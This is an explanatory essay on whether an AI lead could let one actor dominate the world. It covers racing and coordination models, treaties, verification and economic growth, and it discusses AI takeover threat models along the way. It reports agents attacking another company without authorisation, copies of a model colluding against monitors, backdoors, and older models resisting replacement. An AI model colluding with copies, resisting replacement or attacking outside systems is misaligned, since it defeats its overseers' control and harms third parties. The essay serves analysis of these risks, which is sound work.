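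Large organisations also find it hard to act as one because the people at the top don't know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge consists of particular facts about a time and place, which no planner could gather. He concluded that decisions had to be left to the people on the spot. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case for local control, because it can turn what local people know into data that a head office can copy and allows the head office to process far more of that data.

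Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, who could be running the cafés of a chain. Each manager puts effort into a café, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of extra effort by $\lambda$. A manager working without headquarters would get only a fraction $\alpha$ of the value that the two could produce together with that one café. Headquarters can keep track of $K$ cafés at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

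$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

In a chain of 100 cafés with $\alpha=0.2$, if headquarters can keep track of only ten, central ownership is certain to be better when joint direction makes effort 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values. The result also requires that local knowledge can be transferred. If it exists only in the managers' heads, headquarters can't use a café without its manager, and local ownership is always better in the model.

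Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, was an early example. In the 1980s, it used a computer system at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra workers and hand out free samples. Walmart later managed its stock in much the same way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect more capable AI to produce larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they warn that political power may become concentrated as well.

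If computers gave officials detailed instructions, a leader planning a takeover would benefit mainly because fewer people would have discretion. An official who makes decisions can quietly obstruct a plan by delaying it or interpreting an order narrowly. Someone following a computer's instructions has less opportunity to do this. But the arrangement wouldn't guarantee loyalty, because people who no longer make decisions can still quit.

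There are also reasons to leave decisions to people or machines on the spot. AI may lack data on rare situations, the law may require a human judge or doctor, and a drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, faster than a distant headquarters can respond. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions can be especially valuable in turbulent periods. A fast transition would be extremely turbulent, so the shift towards central control might come too late to help a leader during the transition.

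### Whether people would control what they built

All of this assumes that the leader's AI obeys someone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. They argue that a person or group must stay in control of the most powerful AI to have a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely, because development is faster and probably less careful. So even if an explosion puts one project far ahead, it may reduce the chance that any group of people ends up with the advantage.

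They use a simple case to explain why speed is dangerous. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. This argument is weaker if AI does the safety research, since millions of AI researchers may achieve more in a month than people would in a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push most of that AI labour into making AI more capable instead. A group with a comfortable lead would be under less pressure, so their objection applies most strongly to a close race.

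People who expect one country or company to dominate the world and people who expect AI to destroy or disempower humanity disagree largely about whether AI will be controlled. As Amadori and colleagues describe them, both camps expect very rapid progress and think that nobody could restrain a superintelligent AI with hostile goals, but only the first expects AI developers to solve the problem of control in time.

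If the second camp is right, human takeover becomes less likely but AI takeover becomes more likely. One AI might become the singleton, or several AIs might agree to run the world together. It is also possible that nobody would be in charge, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways that could happen. In one, competition makes companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI until people no longer control the outcome, even though each system does what its own users ask. In the other, rapid changes damage one institution after another until society breaks down. The leading project would then have no working economy or government to use its AI on.

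A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI makes it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The coup's leader has to trust the AI to take power and can't easily use people to control it in the meantime. The employees who might refuse to join a coup are often the same people who would notice the AI disobeying, so a leader who gets rid of them to avoid being stopped may lose control of the AI.

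Better methods for controlling AI would make that choice easier for the leader, which would be worse for everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that learning that AI is unlikely to take over could make its catastrophic misuse by people more likely. Making AI reliably obedient protects people from the AI, but it doesn't protect them from whoever gives the orders. The rules that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose are meant to address this by making AI refuse some orders, even from its owner.

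### Whether copies of one model would cooperate

An AI that took over the world would also have to act as one. It would probably work through a huge number of copies, since Chan and colleagues estimated that an automated research workforce would be equivalent to 20 million people.

Copies have a large advantage over human conspirators. Suppose a plan needs 100 participants, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone goes along is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, it is 95%. Real cases lie between these extremes, because people influence one another and copies with different instructions and information may choose differently.

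This uniformity can also work against whoever relies on the copies. If one copy recognises an order as part of a coup and refuses, the others may do the same, and a whole army might desert at once. A single backdoor could also give someone else control of the whole army. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack on an automated force can transfer control of its weapons to the attacker, which a conventional attack usually can't do.

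Copies of a model can have the same values and still want different outcomes. If the model wants the world to be a certain way, all its copies have a reason to work for that world. But if each copy wants to please its own user or keep itself running, two copies may be rivals, just as two equally selfish people are. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the goals that training produces, and nobody can yet check these reliably.

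Copies may also change over time, as they collect different memories or go through further training. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could prevent this by storing a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its workforce with fresh copies. An AI could preserve its own goals in the same way. But a stored model doesn't improve, and a leader in an intelligence explosion stays ahead only by building better ones. Each new generation might have slightly different goals from the last, and the older generation might resist being replaced.

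Cooperation takes skill as well as willingness. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents often did no better than one capable agent. By July 2026, according to METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated without authorisation in an attack on another company, while hundreds of others in contact with them had not taken part. This is good evidence that AI agents can organise themselves against their operators' wishes, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to seize power, which doesn't seem to have been these agents' aim.

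AIs with different goals might still make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make very long-lasting commitments possible, for example if two countries built automated armies that had to obey a treaty. AIs that had escaped human control could perhaps bind one another in a similar way. If the AIs bound by such a deal could together defeat any challenger, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no single AI ruled. If they couldn't, power would stay divided among the AIs. People might have little power in either case.

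A developer can use one copy of its AI to monitor another, but this works only if the copies don't protect each other. A different company's model would probably be a safer monitor, but a developer that is far ahead won't find one as capable as its own.

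## Whether rival developers coordinate, and what follows if they do

A leader that is far ahead of each rival may still be behind all of them combined. The rivals could pool what they know or persuade the leader to slow down along with them. Coordination could therefore keep power divided, as many people hope, but it could also reduce the number of powers. An agreement that nobody could break would itself create a singleton.

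### Four forms of coordination

To illustrate how differently these agreements work, suppose the leading developer knows 300 useful things that nobody has published. Each of its four rivals knows 100, and no two developers know the same ones.

If the four rivals have each discovered a different 100 secrets and they merge or pool their knowledge, they have 400 and overtake the leader, which has 300. If they had all discovered the same 100, pooling would add nothing and they would still be 200 behind. A merger therefore helps most when the rivals have tried different approaches. It also reduces the number of independent developers from five to two. If the leader joins too, there is one developer with 700 secrets and no competitor, and whoever runs it is better placed to take over than any of the five developers was before.

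In a closed cartel, members share with each other and exclude everyone else. If the leader admits one rival, both have 400 secrets and the three outsiders still have 100 each. Neither member can easily dominate the other, but the gap between the leader and the outsiders has grown from 200 to 300. States could form a cartel too. Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks a group of countries would most likely outgrow the rest if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. Amadori and colleagues describe a related hope, in which democracies get far ahead and then offer their rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for not building such AI. The rivals would sign because they knew they had lost, so this would be closer to a takeover than a free agreement.

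Mutual restraint can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on what developers agree to limit. A leader 200 ideas ahead of a runner-up that finds 100 a year is two years ahead. If both agree to work at half speed, the runner-up needs four years to reach the leader's current position. The leader keeps its advantage and has twice as long to use it, although everyone else also has longer to respond. If they instead cap how far either can go, a leader already at the cap must wait, and the runner-up catches up in two years. A cap therefore does more to keep power divided than a speed limit, but the leader has more reason to reject it.

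Developers can also tell one another what they are doing without agreeing to slow down. If they reveal only how capable their models are, the lead stays the same but everyone knows its size. If they also share their research, several stay close to the leader unless it stops sharing at the last moment.

### A coalition as just another project

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo considered the objection that if one country hoarded its technology, the others would share theirs with each other and withhold it from that country. He replied that coalitions to share AI research are harder to build than trade coalitions, because research depends on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition is "just another project", so one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

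The point about face-to-face research will matter less as AI takes over the work. Members of a coalition could copy a model and its research records to one another in hours. That would also make the coalition easier to leave, since a departing member could keep copies of both.

It is fair to call a coalition a project if one director controls its AI, but misleading if ten governments must all approve any important use, because those governments could be far ahead of everyone else and never agree to attack. Kokotajlo partly accepts this distinction. He thinks it would be odd to call the world economy a project with a decisive strategic advantage, because almost everyone takes part in it, but he expects only a few people to control even a broad AI coalition.

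A coalition that wins may also split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world's output, and supposes that any group with more than half can outgrow the rest. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why this fear might not stop them. Some people take the risk anyway, as plotters do when they stage coups that make later coups against them more likely. A common ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government arguments the most convincing. But the government argument doesn't apply to an alliance of states, and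 allies who share an enemy don't always share an ideology. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, were rivals within a few years of defeating Germany together.

Even without these replies, foresight wouldn't protect everyone. Two equal holders can't exclude each other, but two out of three can exclude the third. If there are four, nobody cautious will join a bloc of three, because two of its members could later exclude the third, so all four stay together. If there are five, four can safely exclude the fifth. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. Of Davidson's 100 people, 64 could exclude the other 36 without fearing that some of the 64 would be excluded next.

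### Speed against safety

Developers who don't cooperate may race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. The model has $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

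A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

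- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Each team has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly improves that chance but adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at $s=\mu/(en)$, or at full safety if this is above 1.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, $x$.** It chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take bigger risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.
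- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** Let $\Delta$ be the leader's margin over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up has to go below $s-\Delta$, so it can expect at most $s-\Delta$ from winning. It gets $s(1-e)$ if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if the margin is large enough.

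For example, suppose two teams are bitter enemies with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, where $e=1$ and $\mu=2$. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both take full precautions and the stronger team wins safely. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins with a 40% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's lead of 0.3 limits its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

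Knowledge can also make a race safer. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the leader can see that it has a comfortable margin and take full precautions. If it knew only its own capability, it would run a 10% risk. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
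| 2 teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. Merging five teams into two also helps here, although more teams can be safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capabilities. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Knowing every team's capabilities is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity is low.

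These percentages are useful only for comparison, since the model assumes how much safety a team gives up for speed. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything, so there is one winner no matter how safely the teams behave. So in the model, a merger that lowers the risk of disaster does nothing to keep power divided.

There is some evidence that people behave like the model's teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended much more on their position in the race and their rivals' actions than on their general appetite for risk, though they became more careful when the risk to themselves was high. The participants had far less at stake than a government would, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

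### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the choice to racing or not racing. They start with the view of people who favour a race, then change the payoffs as they add their own objections. The table gives one side's payoff in each situation. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Assumptions | Only this side races | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
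|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race greatly increases catastrophic risk | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Making the race more dangerous doesn't change this, because racing is still better than being the only one to hold back.

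Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant strategy once its reward falls to 3. It is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as holding back against a rival that holds back, and better against one that races. But when cooperation is worth 5, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If the payoffs in the bottom row are taken literally, holding back is the better bet when the other side is more than one-third likely to do the same.

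Restraint could also make sense even against a rival that is racing, if a catastrophe would be much worse than living under that rival's domination. A second racer may then lose more by adding to the danger than it gains by competing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

The assumptions behind the takeover argument make restraint harder. A developer that expects a small lead to become decisive has much to gain from racing while its rivals hold back, and much to lose from holding back while they race, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. It has a reason to stop only if it also thinks the winner would probably lose control of its AI.

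Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that may differ in strength. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses accepts none. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, both states pause, both race, each would pause if it trusted the other, or the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly equal and winning matters a great deal. Moderate uncertainty about whether either can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither can be sure that racing would succeed.

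If only the stronger state pauses, its restraint may give the follower an opportunity, which is a problem for anyone who wants the leader to set an example. Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear a loss of control, and they cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence. But more than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and no pause followed. In the model, the outcome depends on how governments judge the danger, and public opinion is only indirect evidence of that.

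### What developers and governments did in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter, which isn't binding, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

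Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his three-step plan to slow development without halting it. Independent evaluators would first work inside the leading companies. According to the news agency ANI, the companies would then coordinate on the pace of progress, and global cooperation would follow.

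Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that they would get desks, badges, laptops and much the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but the article mentions no matching commitment from him. Anthropic and OpenAI could each withdraw their promise, since no law requires them to give evaluators access.

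President Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

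Axios reported that, four days before the accord, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. This commits the two governments to talk but does not commit them to limit what they build.

All these measures concern transparency or preparation, and none sets a common limit on pace. The slowdowns that did happen were decisions by single companies. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and it didn't need anyone's agreement. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on loses part of its lead.

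The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they learn that a rival is close behind. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting what precautions a company takes without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Each company would then have less reason to suspect that its rivals were skipping precautions.

### Whether competition law stands in the way

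Companies that agree on a common pace may break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may prohibit. A statute on joint research gives only partial protection. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. A US waiver might not be enough for companies that also operate in Europe. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

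Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company agreed to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The lawsuit doesn't show that an agreement exists, since companies may slow down at the same time for their own reasons. But it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage further talks.

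Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats. If that description is right, the exemption would let one company warn another about a dangerous behaviour, but it wouldn't let the two agree to train more slowly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

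The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. This matters for takeover as well as for prices, because if the leading companies slowed down together and regulation kept everyone else out, they would form a closed cartel, whatever their motives. A rule that applied only above a certain level of computing power would leave smaller developers free to catch up.

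American legislation would avoid the legal problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another, but it would not cover China. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

### How anyone could check

An agreement to slow down is of little use if members can cheat unnoticed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows whether a member is complying, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. They think inspectors could monitor large computing clusters fairly easily, but expect monitoring to get harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power that advanced AI needs.

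Inspectors have to look for different things under different agreements. A ban on new data centres above a certain size is relatively easy to check from outside. A limit on using AI for AI research is much harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were being used for, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the companies.

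The independence of evaluators matters too. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for that much income has a reason not to upset it. Evaluators paid from a common fund, or by a government, would have less to lose by reporting a violation.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that states also risk advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive technology or giving a rival opportunities to do harm when they work together on safety. An inspector who can confirm that a training run is permitted may also learn how it works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore treat checking compliance without revealing secrets as an important research problem.

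A deal also has to specify what happens after a violation. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together if a model fails. This makes it clear when to stop, but a developer that has decided to cheat won't report the failure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcing agreements between major powers. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, and threats of sabotage are another option. Sanctions often take years to work, which is too slow if a cheat needs only months to gain a decisive lead.

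### AI 2040

Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a much more open arrangement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026, which he explained on a Lawfare podcast that August. In the scenario, developers going at full speed would build superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to be extremely open with each other about AI research and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control as the most serious problem the delay is meant to address, followed by concentration of power.

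The plan would make takeover less likely, because its ten-year delay would give governments time to react and its openness would make it hard for either side to build a secret lead. Smaller countries might gain less, because the two powers could share with each other and still exclude everyone else.

Openness would also be risky if the agreement failed. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives very high risks when rivals know that they are almost level, as the United States and China would after years of sharing research. In *AI 2040* they have agreed not to race, but if one of them withdrew, both would know that a small cut in safety could decide who won.

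The scenario assumes that governments adopt its plan, so it can show whether the plan would work but not whether they will adopt it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regretted having so little happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American rules would make a deal more likely, while the hawks he disagrees with want assurances from China before the United States restrains itself. If the race is a stag hunt, American rules could persuade China that restraint was safe. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, China would gain by racing anyway, so the rules would have to come with penalties for racing.

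### How an agreement could become a singleton

States usually keep the right to leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That much notice would be useless if an AI transition took only three months. An agreement meant to hold through an intelligence explosion would need inspectors with continuous access and someone with the power to shut down a data centre within days, even in the United States or China.

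An international body with that power would be a singleton if nobody could resist it. Even members that had freely founded it would then have to worry about who controlled it, because no rival could stop a faction that captured the body.

Two powers could instead each keep the ability to detect cheating and restart their own projects. This would keep power divided, but the agreement would last only while neither side could gain a decisive lead before the other restarted. The faster AI could improve, the less time each side would have to respond, and the more closely they would need to watch each other.

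A leader could also create a singleton without ruling it. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project able to take over the world might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Other states might welcome this, especially if they feared one another more than the United Nations. But the United Nations would rely on the leader's AI to enforce the ban, and the leader could still take over unless it also handed over control of that AI.

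## Whether a lead can become economic dominance

A leader that rejects every agreement may still be able to win without a fight. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough, it would end up producing almost everything in the world. Davidson's essay for Forethought on outgrowing the rest of the world covers only the economics, not whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

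### Why the largest economy might pull away

Davidson expects economic growth to keep accelerating once AI and robots can do every kind of work, because a country could then spend part of its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output. A larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, so its lead would widen.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. A common objection is that the tasks only people can do would hold back all the rest. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that workers displaced by machines would move to those tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

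Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world, so having the largest single economy wouldn't be enough. The United States has the largest, with about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another as an economy three times its size, and they would outgrow it.

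He thinks the United States might become economically dominant through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI made the American economy eight times as large relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%, and the same increase would give China about two-thirds. This comparison is very loose, because Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they might not need such a rise if they acted as a bloc.

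Even with more than half of world output, a leader would have to grow a lot to become dominant. Suppose it has 60% of world output, stops trading with everyone else, and each side's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. When the leader's output has doubled, its share has risen only to 67%. Its share reaches 86% when its output has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

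### What it costs to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what those suppliers know. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, in which case a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half.

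This depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If a leader with 60 units loses two-thirds of them while the others lose only a third of their combined 40, the leader is left with 20 units and the others with about 27. The others can then outgrow the leader.

Davidson expects a leader to avoid a sudden break by gradually becoming self-sufficient, or by using the threat of a break to get better terms of trade. If its economy was doubling every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance. But the suppliers could bargain too. Davidson has pointed out that ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead, unless the leader had found a way to stop the runner-up from developing comparable AI.

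The leader would also have to give up many profitable sales abroad to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson doubts that Americans would want to become poorer for a while to exclude other democracies, but a small group that had seized power wouldn't need their approval.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

A leader that had outgrown the world could still lose its advantage once its growth levelled off and others caught up. Davidson suggests it could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, it would keep that share even after its rivals had equally good technology.

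It is less clear whether a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, because other countries would know what was at stake and claim their own share. It would get more if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, so taking resources this way would probably break an international rule, unlike growing faster.

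### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by automating its research before its rivals do and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then have almost all the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality, but very few factories, machines or robots.

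Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars, or four times its annual output. No company could buy half of that, so a company seeking economic dominance would have to build machines that could build more machines before a competitor developed AI as good as its own. He generously assumes that the company has a trillion dollars' worth of capital and nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $2^9=512$ trillion dollars' worth, more than the rest of the world has.

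But he estimated that soon after AI matched human abilities, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a trillion dollars of capital would grow to only 1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach 400 trillion. So he bet against the company, even after deciding that faster doubling was more plausible with the much better AI available after a software explosion.

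The starting assumptions matter less than the doubling time. Much of the world's capital consists of buildings and roads that do little for growth, so the company might need to match only $100 trillion of it, but it would still have to double its own capital about every six weeks. Davidson has since suggested that a six-month lead and $250 billion of starting capital would be more realistic. To reach $400 trillion from there, the company would have to double its capital every 17 days.

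In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They note that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, annual robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

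*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the doubling time from US government data on what each industry buys from the others. In a simplified version with a single industry, let $a$ be the value of the materials used up in making a dollar's worth of output. Let $b$ be the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar's worth each year, and let $\delta$ be the fraction of the equipment that wears out each year. If people consume nothing and all output goes into expansion, the growth rate is

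$$g=\frac{1-a}{b}-\delta$$

With invented values of 0.5 for $a$, 0.75 for $b$ and 0.1 for $\delta$, the economy grows at a rate of 0.57 a year and doubles in a little over 14 months. The real calculation covers 398 industries at once, with robots and computers replacing the workers. Each row of the table adds another cost to those in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with wartime shifts | Doubling time if plants never stop |
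|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Even in the most favourable case, a trillion dollars' worth of capital grows to less than three trillion in nine months. This calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour, so it doesn't rule out monthly doubling. But that would require inventions nobody has made yet, such as very small machines that build copies of themselves.

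These doubling times also apply only to an economy that has already reorganised around making machines. Today's economy has few robots and mostly produces consumer goods and services. Binder expects its total output to take several years to double after AI can do all human intellectual work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

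Davidson mostly treats the lead in AI and the size of the economy separately. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, combines them in one model to see when an early lead grows and when it fades. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that keeps reinforcing itself, so that nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance in time. Like a decisive strategic advantage, it is an ability that the leader need not use.

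The model follows the gaps between two blocs of countries in technology ($\Delta x$), in how widely they use AI ($\Delta z$) and in computing hardware ($\Delta h$). It measures these gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt}=\phi+\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

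$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt}=\xi+\rho\,\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z-\tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt}=\psi+\mu\,\Delta y+\lambda_h\Delta h$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the gap in income per person. If investment adjusts quickly, it is the sum of the technology gap and the gap in the AI that each bloc can actually run. If investment adjusts slowly, income takes longer to reflect those gaps. Sytsma drew the other values at random from these ranges:

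| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's initial advantages in technology, use of AI and hardware, which later fade | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | Whether the technology gap closes through copying (negative) or feeds its own growth (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How quickly the gap in the use of AI closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How quickly the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
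| $\beta$ | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 |
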